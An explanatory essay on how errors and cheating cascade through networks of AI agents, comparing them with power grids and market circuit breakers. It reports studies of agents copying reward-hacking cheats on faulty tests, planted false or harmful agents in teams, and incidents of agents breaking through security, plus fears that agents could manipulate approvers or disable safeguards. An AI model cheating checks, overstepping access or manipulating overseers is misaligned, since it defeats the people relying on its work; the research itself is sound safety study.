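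Provided that claims can circulate, the probabilities soon settle into a pattern in which the sum on the right is the same multiple of *s*ᵢ for every agent. This multiple is the spectral radius of *A*, written ρ(*A*). It measures how strongly the network returns and multiplies whatever circulates in it, and if every agent reads *k* others, it is simply *k*. Each round then multiplies the error by 1 − δ + βρ(*A*). The error grows if this factor is above 1, which means

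βρ(*A*) > δ.

Suppose there are six agents, with β = 0.05 and δ = 0.15. In a full mesh, each agent reads the other five, so ρ(*A*) is 5. The error grows by 10% a round, because 5 × 0.05 − 0.15 = 0.10.

In a star, five workers exchange messages only with a coordinator, and ρ(*A*) is √5, or about 2.24. To check this, suppose the coordinator has a value of √5 and each worker has a value of 1. The coordinator reads five workers, for a sum of 5, and each worker reads only the coordinator, for a sum of √5. In both cases, the sum is √5 times the agent's own value. Since 2.24 × 0.05 = 0.11 is less than 0.15, the error shrinks by about 4% a round and dies out.

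In the mesh, an agent holds the claim for 1/0.15 = 6.7 rounds on average and persuades 0.25 others per round, so each convinced agent convinces about 1.7 more. A claim can spread widely once that number passes 1, which is the same threshold as in the branching process for blackouts.

The condition describes what happens eventually, but the first few rounds can look different. The table shows how a small error, starting from 1, changes under the simplified equation.

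| Rounds | Star, error starts with a worker | Star, error starts with the coordinator | Full mesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 1.20 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 2.59 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.74 | 6.73 |

Even in a network where a coordinator's error will eventually die out, the error spreads for several rounds first. A team that delivers its work after four rounds would get little benefit from the error eventually dying out.

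### What happened in real teams

Xie and colleagues fitted the model to teams of five agents over five rounds. The error reached every agent in the centralized team. In the decentralized team it spread more slowly and reached 98%. The fitted β was 0.67 for the centralized team and 0.37 for the decentralized one, and δ was 0 and 0.025, so agents almost never dropped the error once they had it. βρ(*A*) comes to about 1.3 for the star and 1.5 for the mesh. Both values are far above δ, which puts both networks well past the threshold, so the star's smaller spectral radius did not stop the error from spreading.

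The fits tracked a meaningless codeword, so they measure how readily agents repeat what they read, which may differ from how readily they believe it. Other tests used a plausible but outdated claim in six popular frameworks. The error reached every agent in five of the six, including some teams with a member assigned to review the work. In these tests, it spread through the decentralized teams as quickly as the centralized ones, though the decentralized teams had three members instead of four. It is therefore doubtful that errors generally spread more slowly through decentralized teams.

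The growth condition also fails for a chain, in which each agent reads only the one before it. Nothing returns to an earlier agent, so ρ(*A*) is 0 and the condition predicts that no error can grow. Yet in the fitted chain the error reached 92% of agents by moving down the line, so a network can be safe from runaway growth and still pass one mistake to nearly every agent. Xie and colleagues describe the condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated measure of risk.

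Their clearest result is that errors spread further from the coordinator than from a worker. In two centralized frameworks, an error at the coordinator infected 100% of the system. An error that began with a worker infected 15.9% in one framework and 9.7% in the other.

### A coordinator filters its workers' errors and broadcasts its own

Kim and colleagues found that coordinators limit the spread of errors, while Xie and colleagues found that centralized teams can fail completely. Both findings can hold because the errors started in different places. In Kim and colleagues' teams, most mistakes probably began with the workers, who did most of the work, and the coordinator could catch them before they reached the final answer. When the coordinator itself makes a mistake, no one checks it before it reaches the workers.

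Suppose each of five workers makes a serious mistake on 2% of jobs, independently of the others. If nobody checks their work, at least one mistake gets through on 1 − 0.98^5 = 9.6% of jobs. Now add a coordinator that catches 80% of the workers' mistakes but makes its own on 2% of jobs. Workers' mistakes then get through on 2.0% of jobs, and the total failure rate falls to 3.9%. But about half of the remaining failures come from the coordinator, whose mistakes mislead the whole team. Even perfect checking of the workers would leave the total at 2%.

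Albert and colleagues found the same asymmetry in networks with hubs, which withstand random losses well but are vulnerable to targeted ones. An attacker who can choose where to introduce an error would choose the coordinator, which would make the 80% filter irrelevant.

One result from Kim and colleagues complicates this. When they mixed strong and weak models in centralized teams doing web research, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one. With Anthropic's models, the first kind of team even beat an all-strong team, by 42% to 32%. A coordinator can evidently be mediocre at the task without ruining the team's average performance, but these tests did not measure how far its mistakes spread.

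### Random errors and persuasive ones

The growth condition suggests that extra links are dangerous, because they raise ρ(*A*). Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, found the opposite for a different kind of error. Their agents answered a question separately, revised their answers over two more rounds after reading some of the others, and then voted. In every round each agent had a probability *p* of giving a random answer. The researchers measured resilience as

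*R* = (1/*F*(0)) ∫₀¹ *F*(*p*) d*p*,

where *F*(*p*) is the team's accuracy when each agent fails with probability *p*. A team that never lost any accuracy would score 1. A team whose accuracy fell in a straight line to zero would score 0.5, which corresponds to losing function in proportion to the damage.

Across 30 randomly linked teams, resilience generally rose with the number of agents and links. With carefully chosen links and instructions, teams of 10 to 20 agents scored between about 0.77 and 0.86, so they lost less than proportionally. For ten agents and ten links, the design program that Zhou and colleagues trained gave every agent the same number of links. In a single separate comparison, a layered team was more resilient than a centralized one with the same number of agents and links. A rival method that concentrated links on one agent did far worse on mathematics problems (0.49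 against 0.81), but it also left some agents unconnected and did not improve their instructions, so the concentration of links may not have caused the lower score.

Extra links help against random answers because random answers rarely agree. An agent that reads five answers, two of them random, can still see which answer the other three share. But a convincing false claim stays the same as it spreads, so each extra link gives agents another chance to be persuaded by it. The random failures were also independent by design, like the destroyed stations in Baran's simulations, whereas real models' errors are often correlated.

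A deliberately harmful member falls somewhere between these cases. Chen, Zhen and colleagues (2025), in *MedSentry*, replaced one of five agents in a medical team with such a member and gave the team dangerous requests. Another AI model then scored how well the answers followed medical ethics. After one round of discussion, the score for the opening part of the answer fell by these amounts:

| Arrangement | Fall in safety score |
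|---|---|
| Decentralized | 2.6% |
| Layered | 3.2% |
| Centralized | 6.0% |
| Shared pool | 8.7% |

In the shared pool, all agents drew on one store of information, so a single bad contribution could reach everyone at once. Such a store is a hub even though no agent is in charge of it. Adding agents weakened the effect. The shared pool's score fell by 13.2% with three agents and by 8.8% with six.

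Centralized teams did not recover with more discussion. By the third round their score had fallen by 17.2%, while decentralized teams still lost only 2% to 3%. This fits the idea that a coordinator who has accepted something false will repeat it to everyone. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because the evaluator scored only the leader's verdict in centralized teams but the whole exchange in decentralized ones. Chen and colleagues also ran most of their tests on GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

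### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Agents can also pick up one another's behavior. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Vaid preregistered them, fixing the design and predictions before collecting the data. The experiments covered six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for each round it played. About 80% of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6-luna.

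Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with tests or write code that singled out test cases, and told them to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code and failing or by reporting the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer.

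GPT-5.6-luna cheated in 7% of cases when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file that showed each teammate's code from the previous round and whether the automated check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The jump from 7% to 94% overstates how much a teammate's example alone increases cheating. In the first round, 33% of team members cheated even though the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they read that sentence, while team members without it cheated in 4 of 68. Some problems may also have been more tempting than others, which would increase both the number of cheats in the record and the amount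 of cheating in the next round. A later experiment avoided this problem by varying only the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Most of the increase in cheating came from the first example. Xie and colleagues' model assumes that each example has an independent chance of persuading an agent. On that assumption, three examples should have persuaded about 89% of GPT-5.6-terra agents to cheat, but only 68% did. Agents that resisted the first example were apparently harder to persuade than average, so a model that assumes independence will overestimate how far cheating spreads in well-connected teams.

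### Rejected cheats that agents still copied

Agents often copied a cheat even when the record showed that the system had caught it. Vaid tested this by keeping the code the same and changing only its label. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater lowered copying from 96% to 68%. Most agents also copied a cheat that the record had labeled as rejected from the start.

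In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission in place of the automated check. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who then read it cheated too. Detecting a violation is evidently not enough to stop it from spreading if other agents can still see how it was done.

Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, because it shows what the group tolerates, or it may supply a method that works. The labels affected copying even though the code was identical, which supports the first explanation. But agents also copied rejected cheats, which supports the second, since a rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test. Both explanations could easily be true. In the first experiment, every cheater wrote its own version of the code instead of pasting it in.

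The habit of cheating lasted within a conversation. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Restarting agents between tasks may therefore remove most of the effect, if the record doesn't carry over.

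### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. On one problem, when the honest agents gave no warnings, 11% of the other agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, and 30% cheated three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

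Some agents must have started cheating on their own. The planted cheater had only six neighbors, but 11% of the 191 agents in each network that were not planted is about 21 agents. One likely reason is that they saw honest teammates fail. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none cheated when the record was empty.

Half of the network designs were clustered, meaning that an agent's neighbors were also neighbors of one another, and the rest had random links. Cheating reached 26% in the clustered networks and 34% in the random ones, but the experiment could not establish a difference this small. Every agent read six others in both kinds of network, so ρ(*A*) was 6 in both, and the growth condition would predict no difference in whether cheating took hold.

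In the networks that worked on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, even though each network had a planted cheater. The rise to 30% therefore applies to one problem, and the same model in the same kind of network can produce widespread cheating or none.

### Warnings from honest agents

Warnings worked well if they came early. When an unlabeled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That number fell to 12 after one message in the team chat named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two such messages. In the large networks, warnings from the honest agents held the cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

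The same kind of warning was much less effective once the check had accepted the cheat, with 82% of agents still cheating after reading it, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label. The warning's position also mattered. A note in the record above an honest agent's code had almost no effect: 78 of 84 agents cheated with it and 81 of 84 without it. Vaid suggests that systems should accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and deliver honest agents' warnings before that point.

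### How far the results reach

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results show how cheating spreads once it appears, but little about how often it would appear in ordinary work. In one comparison, 48 of 84 agents copied a cheat that another agent had written, but only 11 of 84 copied one written by the experimenters. An experiment that plants an artificial cheat could therefore badly underestimate how readily cheating spreads.

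Every task was a programming problem that honest work could not pass. This gave agents an unusually strong reason to cheat, since an honest attempt at most jobs has some chance of success. The violation was also easy to copy, and an automatic check could immediately confirm that it worked. A more ambiguous violation, such as leaving an awkward fact out of a report, might spread less because it wouldn't help an agent pass a check, or more because fewer agents would recognize it as a violation.

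The models differed greatly in how often they cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. It probably could have cheated, since it identified the fault each time. But the ranking of the models may depend on the version or the setting. Opus 5.5 was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, and Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues (2026) in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

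Every agent in Vaid's live teams and large networks was a copy of GPT-5.6-luna. A mixed team might include some agents that refuse to copy a cheat. The experiments with warnings suggest that even one or two such agents could protect the rest if they gave a warning before the check accepted the first cheat.

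## Devices that stop cascades, and how they fail

Cheating spread through Vaid's teams because agents could read one another's code. Engineers and regulators have built many devices to interrupt this kind of spread. Some cut connections when trouble starts. Others divide a system into compartments, limit how much can flow through it, or check what passes along its links. All of them work only if someone correctly guessed what kind of trouble to expect.

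### Disconnection in power grids and software

When customers use more power than a grid's generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls. Automatic switches measure the frequency and, if it drops too far (in Europe, from the normal 50 hertz to about 49), cut off groups of customers until demand matches supply again. This automatic load shedding is meant to keep the power on for the other customers.

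Islanding splits a failing grid into parts that can each run alone. Suppose a northern region generates 1,200 units of power and uses 1,000, while a southern region generates 800 and uses 1,000. Together they balance, but if operators separate them, the north must quickly cut generation by 200 units and the south must disconnect a fifth of its demand. The split itself causes a blackout in part of the south, so islanding does the least harm where little power crosses the cut.

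Load shedding corrects only a shortage of power. It could not fix the excess voltage in Iberia in 2025, and cutting off customers can raise the voltage further by reducing the load on the lines.

A software circuit breaker tracks the share of a program's recent calls to another service that have failed or taken too long. When that share passes a limit, the breaker stops the calls and immediately returns an error or a fallback. After a while it lets a trial call through, and if that call succeeds, it allows normal calls again.

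In the earlier example, a slow currency converter filled all 200 places on a server. If the server timed out each converter call after one second, those requests would hold 100 places (100 requests a second × 1 second) and the other requests 90, so the server would have just enough room, with 190 of its 200 places filled. Once the breaker tripped, the converter requests would hold almost no places.

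A breaker blocks some calls that would have succeeded, and it can turn a partial failure into a total one. Suppose ten machines each store a tenth of a shop's customer records, and one of them fails, so one call in ten fails. A breaker set to trip at a 50% failure rate does nothing, while one set to trip at 5% cuts off every customer, including the 90% whose records are still available.

### The five-second pause in the flash crash

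On May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes the joint report by two US regulators on the crash. A mutual fund company had used a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, when traders were already nervous. The price of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. By 2:45 p.m., standing orders to buy E-minis had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of that morning's level.

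CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) describes how the exchange where E-minis trade interrupts cascades of selling. Many traders leave stop orders, which are instructions to sell if the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. If carrying out these orders would move the price beyond a fixed range, the exchange pauses trading. During the pause, people can still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through.

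The pause began at 2:45:28 and lasted five seconds. When trading resumed, the price of E-minis steadied and then rose. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and sold the remaining 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, as prices climbed. Buyers had evidently come back despite the heavy selling, which fits the view that they had mainly needed time to think.

But prices might have turned without the pause, and one event is not enough to rule that out. The recovery was also incomplete. According to FIA, a futures industry association, the gap between buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, but there were still far fewer standing orders than before. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisers thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

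Other pauses that afternoon did harm. Many trading firms had programmed their own systems to stop trading when prices moved too far, and the plunge triggered many of these stops at about the same time. Each firm was protecting itself, like the Spanish power plants that disconnected, but together they removed most of the buyers for some stocks. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from the stocks' earlier values, some at a penny or less and others at up to $100,000. The exchanges later canceled these trades.

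CME Group suspected that poor coordination between stock exchanges made this worse. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some falling stocks, and orders then moved to other exchanges that had fewer buyers. CME Group's timeline supports this explanation for the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares fell to one cent nearly two minutes after New York slowed them, but not for the manufacturer 3M, whose shares reached their low almost five minutes before New York acted. CME Group also had an interest in blaming the stock exchanges. Still, regulators soon required all American exchanges to stop trading a covered stock at the same time, for five minutes, if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

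### The rush to sell before a halt

Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell while they still can, which pushes the price toward the level that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

China's experience in January 2016 made many people take seriously the magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before a halt and push prices toward the limit. Under a new rule, trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of Chinese shares, moved 5% from the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it moved 7%. *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, gives the times. On January 4, the rule's first day, the index reached the 5% limit at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% limit at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On January 7 it reached the limits at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., the second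 about a minute after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

The two limits were close together, so after the first halt traders knew that a further fall of two percentage points would lock them in until the next day. The American limits are 7%, 13% and 20%, and only the last closes the market for the day. China's limits were also low for such a volatile market. BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016) notes that they would have stopped trading 20 times in the previous summer alone.

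Prices might have fallen anyway, because a six-month ban on sales by major shareholders was about to expire. A spokesman for the regulator, quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China's Stock Cut-Off Trigger Gets Mixed Reviews As Market Plummets*, denied that the circuit breaker was the main reason for the slump but conceded that it had done more harm than good.

Jian and colleagues looked for the magnet effect in second-by-second records of Chinese futures trading. Sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached a limit, which did not happen in a comparison period without the breaker. But ordinary volatility did not rise, and neither did the chance that the next price change would be downward. This evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only four days of trading under the rule.

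Better evidence comes from the United States. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models investors who dislike holding shares they cannot sell during a halt. As a halt gets closer, they accept lower prices to sell before it starts. E-mini trading between 2013 and 2020 broadly matched the model, with volatility and trading volume rising as the market neared a limit.

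*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) found the reverse in 3,271 short trading pauses on two European exchanges. Trading slowed as prices approached the limit, and falling prices even began to recover, whether or not traders knew where the limit was. The length of the halt may explain the difference, because traders have much less reason to fear a brief pause than the loss of a whole day's trading. If so, a halt should be long enough for people to check what is happening but short enough that traders don't rush to trade before it starts.

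Chen also doubts that price alone is a good trigger. American trading halted four times in ten days in March 2020, although Chen saw no obvious sign that the market had stopped working (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). Chen suggests looking for direct evidence of disorder instead.

### Compartments

A compartment is in place before anything goes wrong, so nobody has to detect the failure in time. Software companies often divide their servers into cells, each serving only some of the customers.

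Suppose a service has eight servers, and one customer sends requests that crash any server that handles them. If every customer can use every server, the requests crash one server after another until none is left. If the company instead divides the servers into four fixed pairs and assigns each customer to one pair, only the quarter of customers on the same pair lose service.

The company can do better without buying more servers by letting the pairs overlap. Eight servers form (8 × 7)/2 = 28 different pairs. If the company spreads its customers evenly among these, only 1 in 28 has the same pair as the troublesome customer and loses both servers. Another 12 pairs include only one of the crashed servers, and customers assigned to them can switch to their other server. The remaining 15 pairs include neither crashed server.

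| Arrangement of eight servers | Customers fully cut off | Customers with one server left |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by everyone | 100% | 0% |
| Four fixed pairs | 25% | 0% |
| All 28 possible pairs | 3.6% | 43% |

With 100 servers and five for each customer, there are about 75 million combinations, so hardly anyone would share all five with a troublemaker.

Overlapping pairs need spare capacity, however. Each server normally carries half the load of seven pairs. After the crash, each of the six remaining servers also takes over the other half of the load for two of its pairs, so its total load rises by two sevenths, or 29%. If the servers cannot handle the increase, they fail too, and the overlap spreads the failure it was supposed to contain. Fixed pairs avoid this risk because no load crosses between them. Neither arrangement helps if the company installs a faulty update on all eight servers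 at once.

Compartments for AI agents would separate what the agents can read and do. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on this and recommends that agents treat a message from another agent as a limited contribution, not as an instruction. It also suggests that dividing up memory and permissions may hold up better than filtering the text that agents receive, though this is a judgment about where research is heading and the paper does not measure it. Separation also has a drawback. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, agents that worked alone were the most likely to leave out information established earlier.

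### Limits on flow

A throttle caps how much work a system accepts in a given time. CME Group's exchange, for example, slows any connection that sends too many messages a second. It also rejects E-mini orders for more than 2,000 contracts. This cap catches typing errors, but it does not limit a trader's total sales, because the trader can enter many orders.

The fund whose sale set off the flash crash had used a throttle of its own. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the whole market's volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. High volume usually means plenty of buyers, but that afternoon high-speed trading firms were passing the same contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Under the 9% rule, that volume called for the fund to sell about 2,400 more. The throttle therefore allowed faster selling as the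 market weakened. The fund sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier, similar sale, when its methods also considered price and time, the first 75,000 had taken more than five hours.

Queues and spare capacity absorb a surge instead of refusing it. But spare capacity costs money even when it isn't needed, and a long queue can keep an overload going, as it did in simulations by Isaacs and colleagues.

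When a system has to refuse work, someone must choose which work to refuse. During its outage in October 2025, AWS ran short of machines for Lambda, a service that runs customers' programs on request. Engineers held back tasks that could wait so that urgent requests could go through, and they cleared the backlog that afternoon. Throttling like this gives only temporary relief. If callers keep resending refused requests, handling the refusals adds to the system's load.

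### Checks on content

The devices described so far measure loads, prices or error counts. None would stop a single false claim, which can spread through a team of agents without overloading anything. To stop such claims, Xie and colleagues built a filter that sits between the agents, splits every message into separate claims and compares each one with a record of confirmed claims.

The filter passes a claim that follows from the record. It blocks a claim that contradicts the record and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. Most new claims neither follow from the record nor contradict it. In fast mode, the filter passes these on with a label marking them as uncertain. In balanced mode, it checks those from coordinators and other influential agents against outside sources, and in strict mode it checks them all.

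Xie and colleagues planted false claims in three kinds of team, sometimes disguising the claims as company policy or an urgent security fix. Without a defense, the disguised claims reached the final result in more than three quarters of runs in five of six popular frameworks.

| Defense | Uninfected results | Uninfected and usable | Tokens per usable result | Seconds per usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
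| Agents review their own work | 32% | 32% | 12,700 | 92 |
| Filter, fast mode | 89% | 88% | 21,200 | 150 |
| Filter, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,800 | 180 |
| Filter, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,600 | 218 |
| Guard that checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,900 | 99 |
| Guard that checks message routes | 76% | 16% | 13,300 | 65 |

Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and their number largely determines the cost of running it. The two guards in the last rows kept most results clean, but mainly by stopping the work, like a breaker that trips too easily.

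Xie and colleagues report that the filter prevented final infection in at least 89% of runs. That figure is the fast mode's average, not a minimum for every setting, and it includes undisguised claims, which many teams rejected without the filter. On disguised claims alone, the fast mode prevented final infection in about 86% of runs on average. Its worst result was 58%, in a centralized team that received a false claim presented as company policy.

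Detecting false claims did little unless the filter also blocked them. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues let the filter detect false claims but not block them, and only 3% of runs ended uninfected, compared with 2% with no defense in the same test. Vaid's agents likewise copied cheats that a reviewer had already rejected, because they could still read the code.

The filter needs a reliable record to compare claims with. Xie and colleagues supplied a knowledge base for their tasks, but an agent exploring a new subject would make many claims that no record could settle. A mistake in the record would be worse than a gap, because the filter would let the false claim through every time and block any agent that tried to correct it. Xie and colleagues also did not test attackers who adapt to the filter or tamper with the agents' tools.

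### Repairs that make an outage worse

Perrow warned that safeguards add interactions of their own, as AWS's health checks did in the October 2025 outage. The checks removed working machines whose network settings had not yet arrived. These machines often passed the next check and returned to service, then failed again. This switching overloaded the health checks, and their delays triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. The connection errors ended after engineers turned off the failover.

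AWS plans to cap how much capacity one load balancer (a device that shares requests among machines) can remove in this way. The cap limits the damage when the health checks are wrong, but when many machines really are broken, some of them will stay in service.

AI agents can make such repairs more flexible. *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) gave every agent in a team a monitor that replaces the agent if it stops responding or its work repeatedly fails a review. On one set of programming tasks, the team succeeded 75% of the time under normal conditions and 71% when agents shut down at random. The success rate of a well-known framework without such monitors fell from 71% to 7%. The monitors noticed every agent that had shut down, but only 84% of those with garbled instructions. All the agents used the same model, so replacing one would not remove a mistake they all made.

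The engineer Boris Tane had recommended that companies let AI agents respond first to outages in their software and call a person only when they are stuck. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects such agents to fix many outages. But to do so they need permission to change the system without asking, and Hochstein predicts that one day they will face a problem they don't understand and make it worse by trying to fix it. The people who step in will then have to untangle both the original fault and the agents' changes, and perhaps fight agents that keep attempting repairs.

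The two disagree about whether an agent will recognize that it is out of its depth. Hochstein's doubts come partly from incidents at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which agents pursued their goals by breaking through security in ways no colleague would have considered reasonable. Hochstein is making a forecast and gives no estimate of how often this will happen. But the AWS engineers already had to disable an automatic repair, which only followed fixed rules, before they could finish their own. A company that uses agents for this work would at least need a way to stop all of them at once.

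### Proposed safeguards for agent markets

Tomašev and colleagues want AI agents with different owners to trade services inside a controlled market, with safeguards partly modeled on those of stock exchanges. They acknowledge many of these safeguards still need to be developed and report no tests of them.

| Safeguard | Signal | Who could act | Closest existing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiered halts | Surges in transactions, hoarding of resources, rapid creation of new tools | The market's operator | Trading halts, with mixed results |
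| Gated sub-markets | None for permanent gates; capability thresholds for quarantine | Whoever runs the gateways | Cells in software |
| Fees on interactions | Every interaction, or redundant data added to a shared store | Whoever handles payments | Taxes on financial trades |
| Monitoring | Hidden, changing indicators of risk | Independent overseers with access to records | Financial audits |

The halts would begin by raising costs or slowing communication for particular agents. In the worst case, the operator would pause all nonessential activity until somebody had explained the anomaly. The operator would need to decide beforehand what counts as essential. It would also need to track every task that one agent had handed to another, or parts of a halted job would continue elsewhere. Restarting could also be dangerous if millions of agents resumed work at the same moment, as AWS's server-management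 software did when the database it relied on recovered.

Gated sub-markets divide agents into compartments. An agent that runs code, for example, could reach one that retrieves data only through a slow, closely watched gateway. Permanent gates need no trigger, so they depend least on good detection. The operator could also quarantine an agent or group that suddenly improved at test tasks or began creating many new agents. But the market is valuable only if its agents can affect the outside world, and every channel that lets them do so can also let harm spread beyond the market. Tomašev and colleagues suggest having people approve important actions, but admit that agents might overwhelm or manipulate those people.

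A small fee on each interaction would discourage agents from flooding one another with requests. At a tenth of a cent per message, ten would cost one cent and a million would cost $1,000. A fee works slowly, though, because an owner may not see the bill until long after a cascade has ended. It would also make useful messages more expensive, including the early warnings that prevented cheating in Vaid's experiments. Tomašev and colleagues propose another fee for adding data that a shared store already contains, though they concede that redundancy is sometimes desirable.

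Agents can learn where monitoring thresholds are and stay just below them, so Tomašev and colleagues would keep the thresholds hidden and change them. Clapham's results are some evidence that secrecy does not itself cause a rush, but those traders faced only brief pauses and were not trying to evade an overseer. Secret rules also make it harder for honest owners to comply, or to show that an overseer has treated them unfairly.

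A stock exchange can pause trading because the trades pass through it. But to avoid a pause, owners of AI agents could move to a different market, as orders moved to other exchanges in 2010, or let their agents deal with one another directly. Tomašev and colleagues would require every agent in the market to have a registered identity tied to a legal owner, and they call for international agreements so that agents have no unregulated market to move to. They recognize that this needs some central machinery, which is a weakness because a powerful group, or the agents themselves, might take control of it and turn the safeguards off.

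They expect layers of safeguards to be robust if each layer fails for a different reason. But halts, quarantines and monitoring would all rely on the market's records of who did what. If those records were wrong, all three could fail together, just as closed valves kept all the emergency pumps at Three Mile Island from delivering water.

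## Which lessons hold for networks of AI agents

Researchers applied Perrow's theory to AI before today's teams of agents existed. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI systems already had both properties Perrow warned about. They were complex because nobody could fully trace how a trained model reached its output, and tightly coupled because they acted in markets, computer networks or battles faster than people could step in. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Viewpoint*, agreed that AI systems were complex but thought they were not yet tightly coupled, since few products fed one model's output into another. They expected tighter coupling as developers connected more models.

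These judgments conflict less than they seem to, because coupling depends on how people use a model. Maas was thinking mostly of trading programs and weapons, while Bianchi and colleagues had language products in mind. Maas also describes a loosely coupled system, a program that advises on prison sentences. Its mistakes can be serious, but officials act slowly enough to have a chance of catching them.

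Developers can therefore add slack where reactor operators cannot. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car connected to a language model should ask the user to confirm an operation before carrying it out. Suppose a bad instruction starts with one agent, the number of agents it has reached doubles every minute, and people need ten minutes to respond. By then it has reached about 1,000 agents. If confirmation steps stretch each doubling to five minutes, it has reached only four. But these steps also slow down every job where nothing is wrong, and Maas expects competition to push companies and armies toward speed.

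Bianchi and colleagues add two properties to Perrow's list. One is availability, because almost anyone can run an AI model but very few people can build a reactor. The other is incompleteness, meaning that a model is accurate only up to a certain level. Incompleteness makes combinations of failures far more likely. If four independent parts each fail one time in 1,000, they all fail together one time in a trillion. If each fails one time in 20, they all fail together one time in 160,000.

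*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) applies to AI Perrow's dilemma that an organization cannot be both centralized and decentralized. Fast communication between agents might make this less of a problem, but an agent that is a copy of the coordinator may misread an unforeseen failure the same way the coordinator does.

### What groups of agents add

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of agents by what the agents are trying to do. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude. Conflict and collusion occur among banks and traders but have no equivalent in power lines.

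Hammond and colleagues expect networks of AI agents to differ from power grids and financial markets in three ways. The networks may be faster, and they may be larger because software is easy to copy. They may also have more links, because a general-purpose agent can interact with almost any other.

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organization, study agents inside a single company and warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". In one hypothetical case, an agent at a retailer forecasts a surge in demand for old game consoles. A second agent orders huge stocks, assuming prices will stay the same, while a third raises prices by 250%, and the consoles don't sell. Testing the agents one at a time would have found nothing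 wrong, because each did its job, as every part of the Mars Polar Lander did.

### Is a network easier to govern than a single AI?

Despite such risks, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a network of agents may be "a more governable substrate" than a single AGI. They argue that overseers cannot reliably read a single system's internal reasoning but can watch and set rules for what passes between agents.

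There is a good case that dividing a job among several agents makes them easier to oversee than a single model. The agents have to put into messages much of what a single model could work out internally, and an overseer can record, delay or block those messages. The overseer can also limit each agent to the access its job requires, so that an agent that approves payments cannot also request them. Companies have long divided duties this way among employees, whose thoughts they cannot inspect either. If one agent misbehaves, the overseer can remove it and leave the rest running. Tomašev and colleagues also point to corporate law, which can hold a firm liable even when no single employee is fully responsible.

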